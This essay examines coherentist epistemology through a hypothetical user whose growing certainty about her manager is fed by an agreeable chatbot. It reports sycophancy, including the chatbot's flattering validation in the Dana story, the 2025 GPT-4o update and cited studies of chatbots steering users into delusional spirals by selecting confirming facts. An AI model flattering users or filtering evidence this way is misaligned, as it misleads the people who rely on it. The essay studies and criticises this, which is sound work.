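# Coherentist traps in AI-assisted belief formation and self-interpretation

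## What coherentism is and what a coherentist trap is

In epistemology, coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit and support one another as a system. Its main rival, foundationalism, holds that justification ultimately rests on some beliefs that do not get their support from other beliefs. The dispute is relevant when people talk through a worry, a theory or part of their past with a chatbot until it all fits together, as many now do. A person is in a coherentist trap when their confidence rises because their beliefs support one another, while nothing outside the conversation tests those beliefs.

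Justification differs from truth. A justified belief is one that a person holds properly, given their perspective and the aim of believing what is true, but it can still be false. Fumerton, in *Foundationalism*, gives the example of a name: you can be justified in believing that a man is called Harry even if he isn't. (Some philosophers now deny this, and say that a person with a false belief can at most have an excuse for it.) A true belief can also be unjustified. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, someone predicts that Fred will die soon because Fred has a short "lifeline" on his palm. Even if Fred does die soon, the prediction was unjustified.

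Coherentism in this sense is a theory of justification only. An older doctrine, the coherence theory of truth, held that a proposition is true if it coheres with a set of others, but few philosophers still defend it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* shows why with the false proposition "I am a coffee cup", which coheres very well with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

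### The regress of reasons

Suppose you believe that tomorrow is Wednesday because today is Tuesday and Wednesday follows Tuesday. Those reasons are also beliefs, and they justify the first one only if they are justified too. Whatever supports them also needs to be justified, and so on. Philosophers call this the regress problem.

Laurence BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, listed four ways the series of reasons could turn out. It could stop at beliefs that have no justification, go on forever, circle back to an earlier belief, or stop at beliefs whose justification does not depend on other beliefs.

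Ending a series of reasons at an unjustified belief seems hopeless, because it would let anyone justify anything. In *The Structure of Justification*, Hasan imagines a man who believes that aliens have abducted him because they have abducted everyone over six feet tall and he is over six feet tall. His conclusion follows from his premises, but he has no justification for it unless he has some for the claim about tall people. A few philosophers, called infinitists, defend an endless series of reasons. To the complaint that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many beliefs, they reply that the further reasons need only be available to the believer. Hasan objects that adding more beliefs to a series, however many, does not make its members more likely to be true. If the reasons instead form a circle, each belief in it would, as BonJour put it, have to be justified before it could be justified.

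That leaves the foundationalist answer. The usual candidates for basic beliefs are modest ones that don't seem to need an argument, such as the belief that you have a headache or feel tired. Descartes wanted foundations that nobody could doubt, but most later foundationalists ask for less. Weak foundationalists ask only that beliefs such as observations and memories have a little credibility of their own. On their view, coherence among these beliefs can strengthen that support but cannot create it from nothing.

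Coherentists hold that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified because it belongs to that system and fits with it. They think the regress argument goes wrong at the start by looking for what justifies a single belief, as if justification ran along a chain. They often compare a system of beliefs to a web, a raft or a brick arch, whose parts support one another. Critics object that this is still circular, since the system owes its coherence to beliefs that support one another in a ring. Coherentists reply that this objection assumes support can run in only one direction, which is the point in dispute.

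Coherentism is a minority view among epistemologists, although many moral philosophers accept a version of it. BonJour, who gave the view its best-known modern defense in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), later renounced it.

### BonJour's five criteria

Everyone has a feeling for what it is for an account to hang together. It is harder to say what that consists in. In the 1985 book BonJour gave five criteria, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* reproduces. In plain words:

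1. The beliefs must not contradict one another. A system with a contradiction in it is not coherent at all.
2. The beliefs should not make one another improbable. Believing something while also believing that it is extremely unlikely breaks no rule of logic, but it lowers coherence.
3. Coherence goes up with the number and strength of the connections by which some beliefs give reason to accept others.
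4. Coherence goes down if the system falls apart into clusters that have little to do with one another.
5. Coherence goes down with every anomaly, meaning something the person believes to have happened that the rest of the system does not explain.

The first criterion is easy to meet on its own. As Hasan points out, the beliefs that 5 + 7 = 12 and that apples grow on trees are consistent simply because they have nothing to do with each other. The third criterion matters most. The Stanford entry illustrates it with a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the other two, but together they form a story, and any two of them, if true, make the third more probable.

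BonJour did not say how to combine the five criteria, so the list doesn't settle which system is more coherent when one has more connections and another has fewer anomalies. If one simply counts connections under the third criterion, a system will also tend to become more coherent just by growing, because a larger system has room for more of them. The Stanford entry suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs. This matters for long conversations, which quickly produce new beliefs and new links between them.

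All five criteria concern relations among beliefs, and none requires any belief to come from observation. This leaves coherentism open to the isolation objection, that a system of beliefs can be fully coherent and still have no contact with the world.

### How a chatbot produces its replies

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its answers draw on what it learned in training and on its context, which is all the text it is given at that moment. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for programmers who use the company's Claude models, explains that at each turn the model receives the conversation so far plus the user's new message, and that its reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. If the model offers a guess in its second reply, the input for its twentieth therefore includes that guess and whatever the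 user has since built on it.

The context of current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* compares to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application can have the model summarize it and continue from the summary, which may leave out details.

A new chat can carry over information from earlier ones. Claude can write notes in one conversation that the software then places at the start of the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected email accounts. Users can switch the feature off, but deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Many chatbots can also search the web, which can bring in facts that neither the user nor the chatbot supplied. Earlier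 chats can still influence the search, because ChatGPT may use what it remembers about a person to word it.

Training also shapes how a model responds to a person's opinions. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly have people compare or score its replies, then train it to produce more of the kind that score well. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this process can teach the model to favor agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out this possibility mathematically. Something similar happened in the spring of 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training and the model became markedly more flattering. OpenAI later wrote that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that in some cases memory made the problem worse.

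This fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user whether or not the user is right. One friendly reply does not establish it, because a model that agrees with a correct user may be doing its job. The test is whether the model would have agreed just as readily if the user had been wrong. Training can reward agreement, but that does not fully explain sycophancy, which has causes other than ratings.

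### Dana and her manager

Dana, a hypothetical employee, finds in one week that two meeting invitations have gone to the rest of her team but not to her. In the same week, her manager answers one of her questions with a curt email and then asks for her project files. That evening, she describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether she is reading too much into it.

The chatbot replies that her concern is understandable, and that missing invitations, a change of tone and a request for files can be early signs that a manager is easing someone out. Dana had thought of the request for files as a nuisance, but now it looks to her like a handover. She remembers that her manager canceled their last one-to-one meeting, which she had put down to a busy week, and the chatbot fits that into the same explanation. By the time she goes to bed, she believes her manager is pushing her out.

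The next evening Dana talks about herself, mentioning a close friend from university who drifted away and a former employer who cut her job. The chatbot remarks on a pattern in these episodes, and Dana sums it up by saying she has always been "the one who gets discarded". A day later her manager thanks her warmly in the corridor. Dana tells the chatbot about this too, and together they interpret it as the manager keeping up appearances. She still has not asked anyone why her name was missing from the invitations.

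Dana has reached two conclusions of different kinds. The first, that her manager is pushing her out, is a belief about the world, which people and documents could confirm or refute. The second, that she is "the one who gets discarded", is a self-interpretation, an account of her own motives, past, character or experiences, and it is much less clear what would refute it. Each conclusion supports the other. If people have always discarded Dana, it is no surprise that her manager is pushing her out, which in turn becomes further evidence that people always discard her.

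By BonJour's criteria, her beliefs have improved. At the start of the week, she had several small, unconnected anomalies. By the end, a single explanation covers them all. It also explains events from her student days and easily accommodates a friendly word in the corridor.

### A working definition of the trap

A conversation between a person and a chatbot is a coherentist trap when it meets four conditions together.

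1. **The beliefs come to support one another more.** Dana's scattered incidents become parts of one account, and the account of the manager and the account of her life lend each other weight.
2. **The new support comes from the two parties' replies, and not from the matter itself.** The invitations, the email and the request for files are real events, and they give Dana some reason to wonder. Everything after that came from talk. The model did contribute a general notion of how dismissals tend to go, but about this particular manager it had only what Dana had typed.
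3. **Confidence rises with the mutual support.** Dana went from asking whether she was reading too much into things to being sure, and she became surer as the story became tighter.
4. **The two parties do not look for contrary evidence, or they reinterpret it when it turns up.** A colleague could have told Dana in a minute whether the manager had asked the whole team for files. The thanks in the corridor did count against her theory, a little, until she and the chatbot explained it away.

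This is a working definition, not a clinical category. It sets no threshold for how much support or confidence is too much, so some cases will be borderline. The definition also allows the beliefs to be true. Dana's manager may really be pushing her out, but Dana's evenings with the chatbot don't justify her certainty, just as a short line on Fred's palm didn't justify predicting his death.

A false answer from a model is not by itself a coherentist trap. Suppose a man asks a chatbot what year a local bridge opened, gets the wrong year, and believes it. His belief comes from one source, no web of other beliefs supports it, and his conviction isn't growing, so he will most likely drop it when he sees the date carved on the bridge.

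It is also not a trap when a person and a chatbot arrive at a tidy theory and then test it. Suppose a woman's car starts badly on cold mornings, has dim headlights, and works well after a long drive. She and the chatbot work out that a failing battery would explain all three. Like Dana on the first evening, she has a few real observations and an explanation that ties them together. Then she tests the battery with a meter. A healthy reading would have counted heavily against the theory, whatever she and the chatbot had said to each other, and she was ready to accept one. The reading is low, and she becomes more confident in the theory because of that measurement.

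## The isolation objection applied to conversation with a chatbot

The battery meter would have shown a different number if the battery had been healthy, but Dana's evenings with the chatbot included no such check. Philosophers raised this kind of worry long before chatbots, in the isolation objection to coherentism. Coherentists have answered it in several ways, one of which seems at first to support Dana's beliefs.

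Step by step, the objection runs:

1. If a belief about the world is justified, the believer has some reason to think it likely to be true.
2. Coherence consists only in relations among beliefs.
3. Beliefs can stand in those relations whatever the world is like.
4. So the coherence of a set of beliefs is not, by itself, a reason to think them likely to be true.
5. So coherence by itself does not justify a belief about the world.

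BonJour accepted step 1. *Coherentism Discomposed* (Haack 1992) describes how he tried to show that beliefs meeting his standards would probably be true. Step 2 follows from what coherence is, and the argument depends mostly on step 3. A careful crime writer can invent a murder and write a few hundred claims about it that explain one another perfectly. Replying that people rarely make up their beliefs this way, and get most of them by looking and listening, concedes that coherence does not justify those beliefs alone, because looking and listening do part of the justifying.

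The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a version of the isolation objection that does not mention truth. In this version, a brain in a vat has received false experiences all its life. Its belief that there is a computer in front of it is false, yet what the brain seems to see and feel is part of what justifies the belief. A theory on which only beliefs count leaves out that experience. Both versions count only against the claim that coherence is enough for justification. A philosopher who thinks coherence is necessary but not enough can add a requirement about experience.

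The events of Dana's week were real, so her beliefs are still partly connected to the world. The isolation objection applies to the interpretations she and the chatbot based on those events, such as the idea that the thanks in the corridor were for show.

### A second story that fits the same facts

Suppose Dana has booked two weeks of holiday for next month and never mentioned it to the chatbot because it didn't seem relevant. Suppose also that her department is about to reorganize. The events of her week then have at least two explanations.

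| What happened | The manager is pushing Dana out | Reorganization and holiday cover |
|---|---|---|
| Two invitations went to everyone but Dana | The manager is already planning without her | The meetings concern the weeks when she will be away |
| The manager sent a curt email | The manager has lost interest in her | The reorganization has eaten up the manager's week |
| The manager asked for her files | It is a handover before a dismissal | A colleague needs them while Dana is away |
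| The manager canceled their one-to-one | The manager is avoiding her | The manager had no time |
| The manager thanked her warmly | The manager is keeping up appearances | The manager was grateful |

Each story is consistent and explains all five events, but they disagree about the one thing Dana wants to know. This is a small example of the alternative systems objection. For any coherent system of beliefs there are others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it, so coherence doesn't show which is true. Erik Olsson's September 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism keeps both this objection and the isolation objection near the start. It adds that if coherence were enough for justification, the beliefs in a rival system would be justified only for someone who believed that system. This qualification helps little here because Dana could come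 to believe either story.

Some epistemologists hold that a justified belief need only be reasonable from the believer's own point of view, not objectively likely to be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that this avoids the objection, because it is hard to see how someone could reasonably hold a system just because it is coherent while believing that many incompatible systems are equally coherent. Once Dana has seen the holiday story, the coherence of her own gives her little reason to prefer it. She might answer that hers also explains the lost friend and the lost job. It does, but a story that explains more also makes more claims that could be wrong.

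### Whether experience can be a reason

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, argued in 1986 that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". If he is right, the coherentist cannot make the obvious repair of saying that experience itself justifies some beliefs.

His argument is a dilemma about perception. Dana's experience of seeing the email either has a claim as its content, such as "this email is two lines long", or it doesn't. If it does, Dana has to believe that claim before it can support anything else, so her belief does the justifying. If it doesn't, the experience can't stand in any logical relation to her beliefs. It can only cause them, and causing a belief isn't enough to justify it.

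Foundationalists reply that support need not be logical. Even if an experience makes no claim, it can make a belief more probable, or the truth of the belief can explain the experience. They also suspect Davidson of confusing having a justified belief with being able to show that it is justified. A small child who sees a dog may be justified in believing that a dog is there without being able to show why.

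Davidson thus gives experience only a causal role. On his view, the text on Dana's screen causes her to believe that the chatbot wrote certain words, and that belief can then support others. A colleague's email would do the same. The principle that only beliefs are reasons does not distinguish the chatbot from the colleague, even though the colleague works with the manager. Davidson also argued, on separate grounds, that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Even if he was right, Dana could still be wrong about her manager.

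### BonJour's observation requirement

BonJour tried to let observation in without breaking the rule that only beliefs justify. He started from what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which arise in us involuntarily and without inference. You glance at the desk and find yourself believing that there is a red book on it. In the reconstruction by Haack, the belief then gets its justification from an argument:

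1. I have a spontaneous, apparently visual belief that there is a red book on the desk.
2. Conditions are normal (the light is good, I have not taken hallucinogenic drugs).
3. Spontaneous visual beliefs in such conditions are likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

The belief originates outside the system, but the reasons for keeping it are all other beliefs. BonJour then added his Observation Requirement, under which the beliefs in a system are not even candidates for empirical justification unless the system attributes high reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs.

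BonJour expected this to answer both objections. People don't choose their spontaneous beliefs, so these can conflict with what they already think. If a system stays coherent for a long time while such beliefs keep arising, he argued, the best explanation is that it roughly matches reality. He also argued that a real person would have to hold any rival system over time, and an invented one would soon conflict with that person's observations.

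Haack found that the requirement can mean two things. It may demand only that people *believe* they have spontaneous beliefs and that these are reliable. This reading is consistent with coherentism, but people can believe they are receiving observations when they aren't. Or it may demand that they really have such beliefs, prompted by their senses. This reading guarantees the input, but justification then depends on something besides relations among beliefs, so the theory is no longer coherentist. Haack showed that BonJour shifted between the two readings. He first wrote that the requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world", but some thirty pages later he dropped the words "at least apparent".

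Michael Williams raises a different objection, quoted in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013). He argues that coherentists treat their criteria as fixed points that regulate every other belief, which gives the criteria a foundational status and makes coherentism a kind of foundationalism from the top down.

In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) eventually conceded that a coherentist theory can contain "a semblance of empirical input" but cannot guarantee genuine input. The alternative systems objection also returns, since each rival system can include the belief that it is receiving observations. He had earlier replied that the invented observations would not actually occur. But he now saw that to know which spontaneous beliefs actually occur, a person needs a direct awareness of their own beliefs that a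 coherentist isn't entitled to assume. He still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component.

### Reading a reply as an observation

When a reply appears, Dana looks at the screen and finds herself believing, without inference, that the chatbot has written that a request for files can be an early sign of dismissal. This belief is as spontaneous as the one about the red book, and BonJour's argument supports it just as well, because the light is good and beliefs about what is written on a screen are usually true. So the words are probably there, and Dana has received input from the world.

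Dana, though, has received information about a screen. To reach a conclusion about her manager, she also needs the premise that what the chatbot writes about this manager tends to be true. Suppose a colleague had written instead, "I'm covering for you next month, so she asked for your files." Dana would have read those words just as involuntarily, but they would have depended on what the colleague had seen and heard at work, whereas the chatbot's words about the manager depended on what Dana had typed.

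One can test this by imagining that the manager had only been arranging holiday cover, with everything else unchanged. Dana would have had the same week and typed the same account of it, so the chatbot would have had no reason to reply differently. Its reply does not depend on the manager's intentions, which are what Dana wants to know. Outside evidence is information whose content does not depend on what the user and the model have already said to each other. A reply that restates Dana's story in better prose is an observation, but not outside evidence about the manager.

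Haack's stricter reading of the requirement doesn't help here, because Dana's belief about the screen does come from her senses. For conversations with a chatbot, it is more useful to ask what a belief's content depended on before the belief arose than to ask how it arose, such as whether it was involuntary or came through the eyes.

BonJour's long-run argument also loses its force. Staying coherent through a stream of observations supports a system of beliefs only if those observations could have upset it. Two philosophical papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that a chatbot's replies often upset a user's beliefs. *Speaking to No One* argues that a chatbot's output is optimized to match the user's expectations and emotional tone, so the narratives that people build with it are rarely challenged from inside the conversation. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* argues that these conversations lack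 "epistemic friction", the resistance that other people in a shared world ordinarily put up. Both arguments are conceptual, and the claim that challenges are rare does not rest on a count.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzes data from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional, covering more than 390,000 messages. It distinguishes four pathways of influence, including the person's effect on the chatbot and the chatbot's effect on the person. The strongest pathway carrying delusions through a conversation was the chatbot's influence on itself. In conversations like these, then, a new message from the chatbot depends heavily on its earlier ones, and a user who treats it as a fresh observation is partly counting earlier text again. Because these conversations had all become delusional, the finding does not show how much this happens in ordinary chats.

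A chatbot could also have suggested the holiday story to Dana on the first evening. That reply too would have rested on what she typed, so it would not have been outside evidence about the manager. It would still have helped her by showing that her facts had another coherent explanation.

### Thagard's data and Haack's clues

Other philosophers gave experience a say of its own. Paul Thagard, who also builds computer models of reasoning, treats coherence as a sorting problem. Some claims fit together, so that one should accept both or reject both, and others conflict, so that one should accept one and reject the other. The task is to divide the claims into accepted and rejected so as to respect as many of these constraints as possible. Seven principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, say what fits with what. In plain words:

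- **Symmetry.** If one claim coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
- **Explanation.** A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with one another. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker the coherence.
- **Analogy.** Similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence cohere.
- **Data priority.** Claims that describe the results of observation have some acceptability on their own.
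- **Contradiction.** Contradictory claims are incoherent with each other.
- **Competition.** Two hypotheses that explain the same thing are incoherent with each other, unless one explains the other or they explain something together.
- **Acceptance.** How acceptable a claim is depends on how well it coheres with the rest.

The theory concedes something to experience through data priority. The Stanford entry classes it as weak foundationalism for that reason, a drawback that seems worth accepting because data priority gives the theory an answer to the isolation objection.

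Giving the data some weight of their own stops Dana from ignoring what she saw, but it doesn't help her choose between her two stories, because both account for all five events. Each story also needs two main hypotheses. Hers are that the manager is hostile and that the manager is pretending, while the other story's are a reorganization and a holiday. The analogy principle may even favor her story, because being dropped by a manager resembles being dropped by a friend and by an employer. Dana needs a new observation to choose between the two.

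In a conversation that runs over several evenings, Dana can also easily start treating the chatbot's suggestions as data. She observed the chatbot write that the thanks might be for show, but she may begin to reason as if she had observed that they were for show.

Haack calls her own theory foundherentism because it combines parts of foundationalism and coherentism. She compares justification to solving a crossword, where the clues correspond to experience and the crossing entries to a person's other beliefs. A good answer has to fit both. In *Reply to BonJour*, Haack (1997) argues that the degree of justification depends on how strongly the evidence supports the belief, how secure the reasons are independently of that belief, and how comprehensive the evidence is. She also requires some of the evidence to come from experience.

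BonJour found this promising but thought Haack had skipped Davidson's difficult question of how an experience that makes no claim can support a belief that does. He accused her of settling the matter by stipulation. Haack answered that she was spelling out standards people already use. Asked what justifies her in thinking there is a woodpecker in the tree, she would say that she can see it, in daylight, from ten feet away. This describes the practice well, but I doubt it would satisfy someone who wanted to know why the practice is a good one.

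The theory doesn't need that last answer to handle Dana's case. Her belief that the request for files was a handover is hardly more secure than her belief that her manager is pushing her out, so the first belief can't give the second much support. Her evidence is also far from comprehensive, since she left out her own holiday and asked nobody at work. In the crossword analogy, she and the chatbot have been choosing words that fit the letters already in the grid, while reading hardly any of the clues.

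### What the model's training and the web add

A serious objection to all this is that a person and a chatbot hardly seem isolated. Unlike a crime writer, a language model learned from an enormous record of what people have seen, measured and argued about, including a great deal about managers and dismissals. Many chatbots can also search the web. A person talking to one therefore has more contact with the world than a person brooding alone.

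Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, describes a common reason for optimism about language models. If truths support one another as well as being consistent, a model might use those connections to fill gaps in what it has learned and to correct errors. Coherence with a large body of mostly true text would then be some sign of truth, because the people who wrote the text had supplied the observations. A weak foundationalist can accept this, and it explains why the woman with the failing battery was right to take the chatbot's diagnosis seriously even before she found a meter. Queloz is less sure that truths about value support one another in this way.

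In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask a different question, which is whether norms of coherence apply to the models themselves. A model could satisfy such norms perfectly and still have no knowledge of Dana's office.

The objection falls short here because contact with the world in general is not contact with the particular matter in question. The model may have learned from its training how dismissals usually go and how often a request for files has no further consequences, but its training does not include what Dana's manager intends. General knowledge can make one story more plausible than the other from the start, but it adds no further support when the chatbot repeats it on a second and third evening.

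Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, offers a measure that makes the point exact. He calls it the observability gap:

$$\text{Gap}(C, O) = 1 - \frac{I(O; C)}{H(C)}$$

Here $C$ stands for the causes and $O$ for what the reasoner can observe. $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the causes, and $I(O; C)$ is how much of that uncertainty the observations remove. A gap of 0 means that the observations fully determine the causes, and a gap of 1 means that they provide no information about them.

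Chacón Sartori devised this for technical problems, but it also applies to Dana's case. Suppose her two stories are the only candidates and are equally likely at first. Her uncertainty is then one bit, as with a coin toss. If the events she typed in are just as likely under either story, they remove none of that uncertainty, and the gap is 1. (Real events would probably favor one story a little.) If the agendas of the two meetings would settle which story is right, reading them removes the whole bit and the gap falls to 0. Discussing the original events for longer leaves the gap at 1, however intelligent the model is, because those events don't contain the missing information.

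His experiments show that an explanation can stay coherent across such a gap. In one, a language model suggested ways to make computer programs run faster and explained why each should work. The explanations were internally consistent, but only 41% of them matched what was happening in the machine. The suggestions succeeded more often than the explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. One change sped up the program, but not by the mechanism the model had given. In another task, the model adjusted the settings used to train a machine-learning model, where the relevant signals are easier to see. There, 90% of the explanations were accurate, but only 60% of the actions worked.

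Chacón Sartori takes the 41% as evidence against pure coherentism, and it is good evidence at least that coherent explanations can often be wrong. He also counts the failed actions against pure foundationalism, which is less convincing because foundationalism is a theory of when beliefs are justified, not of how well people with justified beliefs act. He tested two technical domains, so his results show that coherent explanations can be inaccurate but not how often this happens elsewhere.

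Whether a person and a chatbot are isolated therefore depends on the question they are discussing and the sources they consult. If the question is whether two medicines interact, a web search can find outside evidence. No public page records what Dana's manager has in mind, but a chatbot with access to Dana's calendar and work email might find agendas showing that both meetings concern the weeks of her holiday, and tell her so. The agendas would be outside evidence even though she learned of them through the same chat window as everything else.

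A search that returns only true information can still mislead if the chatbot chooses which results to pass on. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, talking to a chatbot that favors what the user already thinks. Even when limited to true statements, the chatbot could drive the user into a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which confidence in a false belief keeps rising, by presenting only facts that confirmed the user's view. Each fact may come from outside the conversation, but which facts the chatbot selects depends on what the user has said. Dana could receive twenty accurate articles about how employers ease people out, and none about holiday cover, without learning anything about her manager.

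## When agreement between a user and a model counts as evidence

By the end of the week Dana and the chatbot agree about her manager, and agreement is often good evidence. Police interview witnesses separately because matching stories count for more when the witnesses haven't heard each other. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis used this idea to explain how coherence can support a belief. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. One alone would hardly persuade anyone, but together they make the story highly probable, because there are so many false stories they could have told that they would be unlikely to all tell the same one by chance.

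Lewis added that each witness must have at least a little credibility to begin with, or no amount of agreement will help. BonJour, while he was still a coherentist, drew the opposite lesson from the same example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", provided the witnesses are independent. Pure coherentism depends on BonJour being right, because it requires coherence to create justification from nothing. If Lewis was right, the coherentist has to accept weak foundationalism instead.

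### Why worthless reports stay worthless

We can settle the dispute with probability theory once both sides state it exactly. Let $A$ be the claim in question, $E_1$ one witness's report that $A$ is true, and $E_2$ another witness's report of the same. $P(A \mid E_1)$ is the probability of $A$ given the first report, and $\neg A$ means that $A$ is false. All the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The dispute then concerns three conditions.

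Conditional independence holds if, once the facts are fixed, one report does not make the other more or less likely:

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A) \quad \text{and} \quad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$$

Under nonfoundationalism, neither report changes the probability of the claim when taken alone:

$$P(A \mid E_1) = P(A) \quad \text{and} \quad P(A \mid E_2) = P(A)$$

Coherence justification holds if the two reports together raise it:

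$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) > P(A)$$

BonJour's position requires all three to be possible at once. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that they are not, and Erik Olsson published a more general proof in 2002. The argument is short if one works with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. (A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.) Bayes's theorem then reads:

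$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, A)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A)}$$

The last two fractions are likelihood ratios. Each gives how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

1. If a report leaves the probability of $A$ where it was, the witness must be just as likely to make it when $A$ is false as when $A$ is true. So nonfoundationalism makes $P(E_1 \mid A)$ equal to $P(E_1 \mid \neg A)$, and the middle fraction is 1. In the same way, $P(E_2 \mid A)$ equals $P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$.
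2. Conditional independence lets us drop $E_1$ from the last fraction, which becomes $P(E_2 \mid A) / P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$. That is also 1.
3. The odds have been multiplied by 1 twice, so $P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = P(A)$.

*Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) illustrates this result with an example. Tim and Tam each flip a coin to decide whether to report that an event happened. Both coins land heads, so both report it. Their agreement gives us no evidence about the event, and agreement among a thousand such witnesses wouldn't either.

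If two agreeing reports are conditionally independent and each has a likelihood ratio above 1, together they support the claim more than either does alone. Without conditional independence, they may not, and two reports that each support a claim can even count against it when combined.

Coherentists can reply that they never had to accept nonfoundationalism in this form. According to Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, they hold that no belief is justified without support from other beliefs, but they can still grant that a single witness has some credibility. This may save coherentism as a theory of where justification comes from, but it doesn't make anyone's agreement more informative, since a report still needs a likelihood ratio above 1 to raise the odds.

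### Huemer's second thoughts

Huemer later decided that his proof had not refuted coherentism. He published his doubts first in *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007) and later set them out in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. He had assumed conditional independence in order to rule out a witness who simply copies another, but a weaker condition is enough for the coherentist's purposes:

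$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) > P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A)$$

For two witnesses' agreement on $A$ to count as evidence for it, the second must be more likely to concur if $A$ is true than if it is false, given that the first has asserted it. The likelihood ratio for the second witness's agreement is then above 1, even if the ratio for the first witness's assertion is exactly 1.

Suppose that one of ten suspects is guilty, each with the same probability, and that the witnesses are either all honest, with a probability of 10%, or all liars. Honest witnesses name the culprit, and each liar picks an innocent suspect at random. When one witness names John, the probability of his guilt stays at 10%, because a witness has a 10% chance of naming him whether he is guilty or not. When a second witness also names him, the probability rises to 50%, and with a third it rises to 90%. Liars would rarely name the same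 innocent suspect, so the agreement is evidence that these witnesses are honest. This is very close to what BonJour had in mind. Lewis worked with a weaker notion of independence that allows such cases.

Huemer noticed that the repair has an odd side effect. If neither of two witnesses names John, the probability of his guilt also rises, to about 11%. To avoid this, Huemer redefined a witness's report as lacking credibility if it leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does *not* back it up. The coherentist's conditions can then all hold together without the side effect. Olsson objects in the Stanford entry that this saves coherentism by giving up the standard definition of independence, which has proved useful across philosophy and computer science. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

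Poston defends BonJour without probabilities, using Thagard's principles of explanatory coherence. He scores each possible verdict by how many of the links and conflicts among claims it respects. With a single report, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" tie at 2 points each. With two agreeing reports, the verdict that both witnesses are truthful and independent gets 12 points, and the verdict that they are misleading and in collusion gets 11. The one-point difference comes from the evidence that nobody has observed any contact between the witnesses.

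Dana's chatbot read her account before it replied, so the two were in contact, and that counts against treating their agreement as evidence. So even a defender of BonJour's intuition, who counts a lack of contact between witnesses in favor of what they say, has to ask how the chatbot came to agree with her.

### Dana's odds

Suppose Dana should start out 10% confident that her manager is pushing her out. A colleague who works with the manager then tells her, without being asked, that this is happening. If he is four times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false, her odds should go from 1:9 to 4:9, which is 31% confidence. If a second colleague, who has not talked to the first, gives an equally strong report, her odds should rise to 16:9, or 64%.

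Suppose Dana takes the first colleague's remark to the chatbot instead, and it agrees that her manager is pushing her out. Suppose also that it would agree 95% of the time if she were right and 90% of the time if she were wrong. The five-point gap allows for the chance that it picks out a detail in her account whose importance she missed. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

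| After the first colleague's report (31%) | Likelihood ratio | Dana's confidence should be |
|---|---|---|
| A second colleague independently says the same | 4 | 64% |
| The chatbot agrees | 1.06 | 32% |
| The chatbot disagrees | 0.5 | 18% |

Disagreement is much stronger evidence than agreement here, because the chatbot disagrees only about one time in twelve and is twice as likely to do so when the user is wrong as when she is right. Someone who uses an agreeable chatbot should therefore take its occasional objections seriously.

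The value of a source's agreement depends on the ratio between how often it agrees with people who are right and how often it agrees with people who are wrong. If the two rates are equal, its agreement is no use, however high they are. If a chatbot agreed with only 40% of users who were right, but with 10% of those who were wrong, its agreement would be as informative as the colleague's.

Over several evenings the chatbot agrees with Dana ten times. If she treats each agreement as an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 4, she multiplies her odds by 4 ten times, to about 466,000 to 1. With the correct ratio of 1.06, ten independent agreements would bring her to only 43%. But the agreements aren't independent, because each reply has the earlier replies in its input. Once the chatbot has agreed, it will probably keep agreeing whether or not she is right, so she should stay close to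 32%. These rates are invented, but no plausible rates would bring her anywhere near 466,000 to 1. Discounting agreement is not a complete defense, though, since simulated users who reason perfectly can still be drawn into a delusional spiral.

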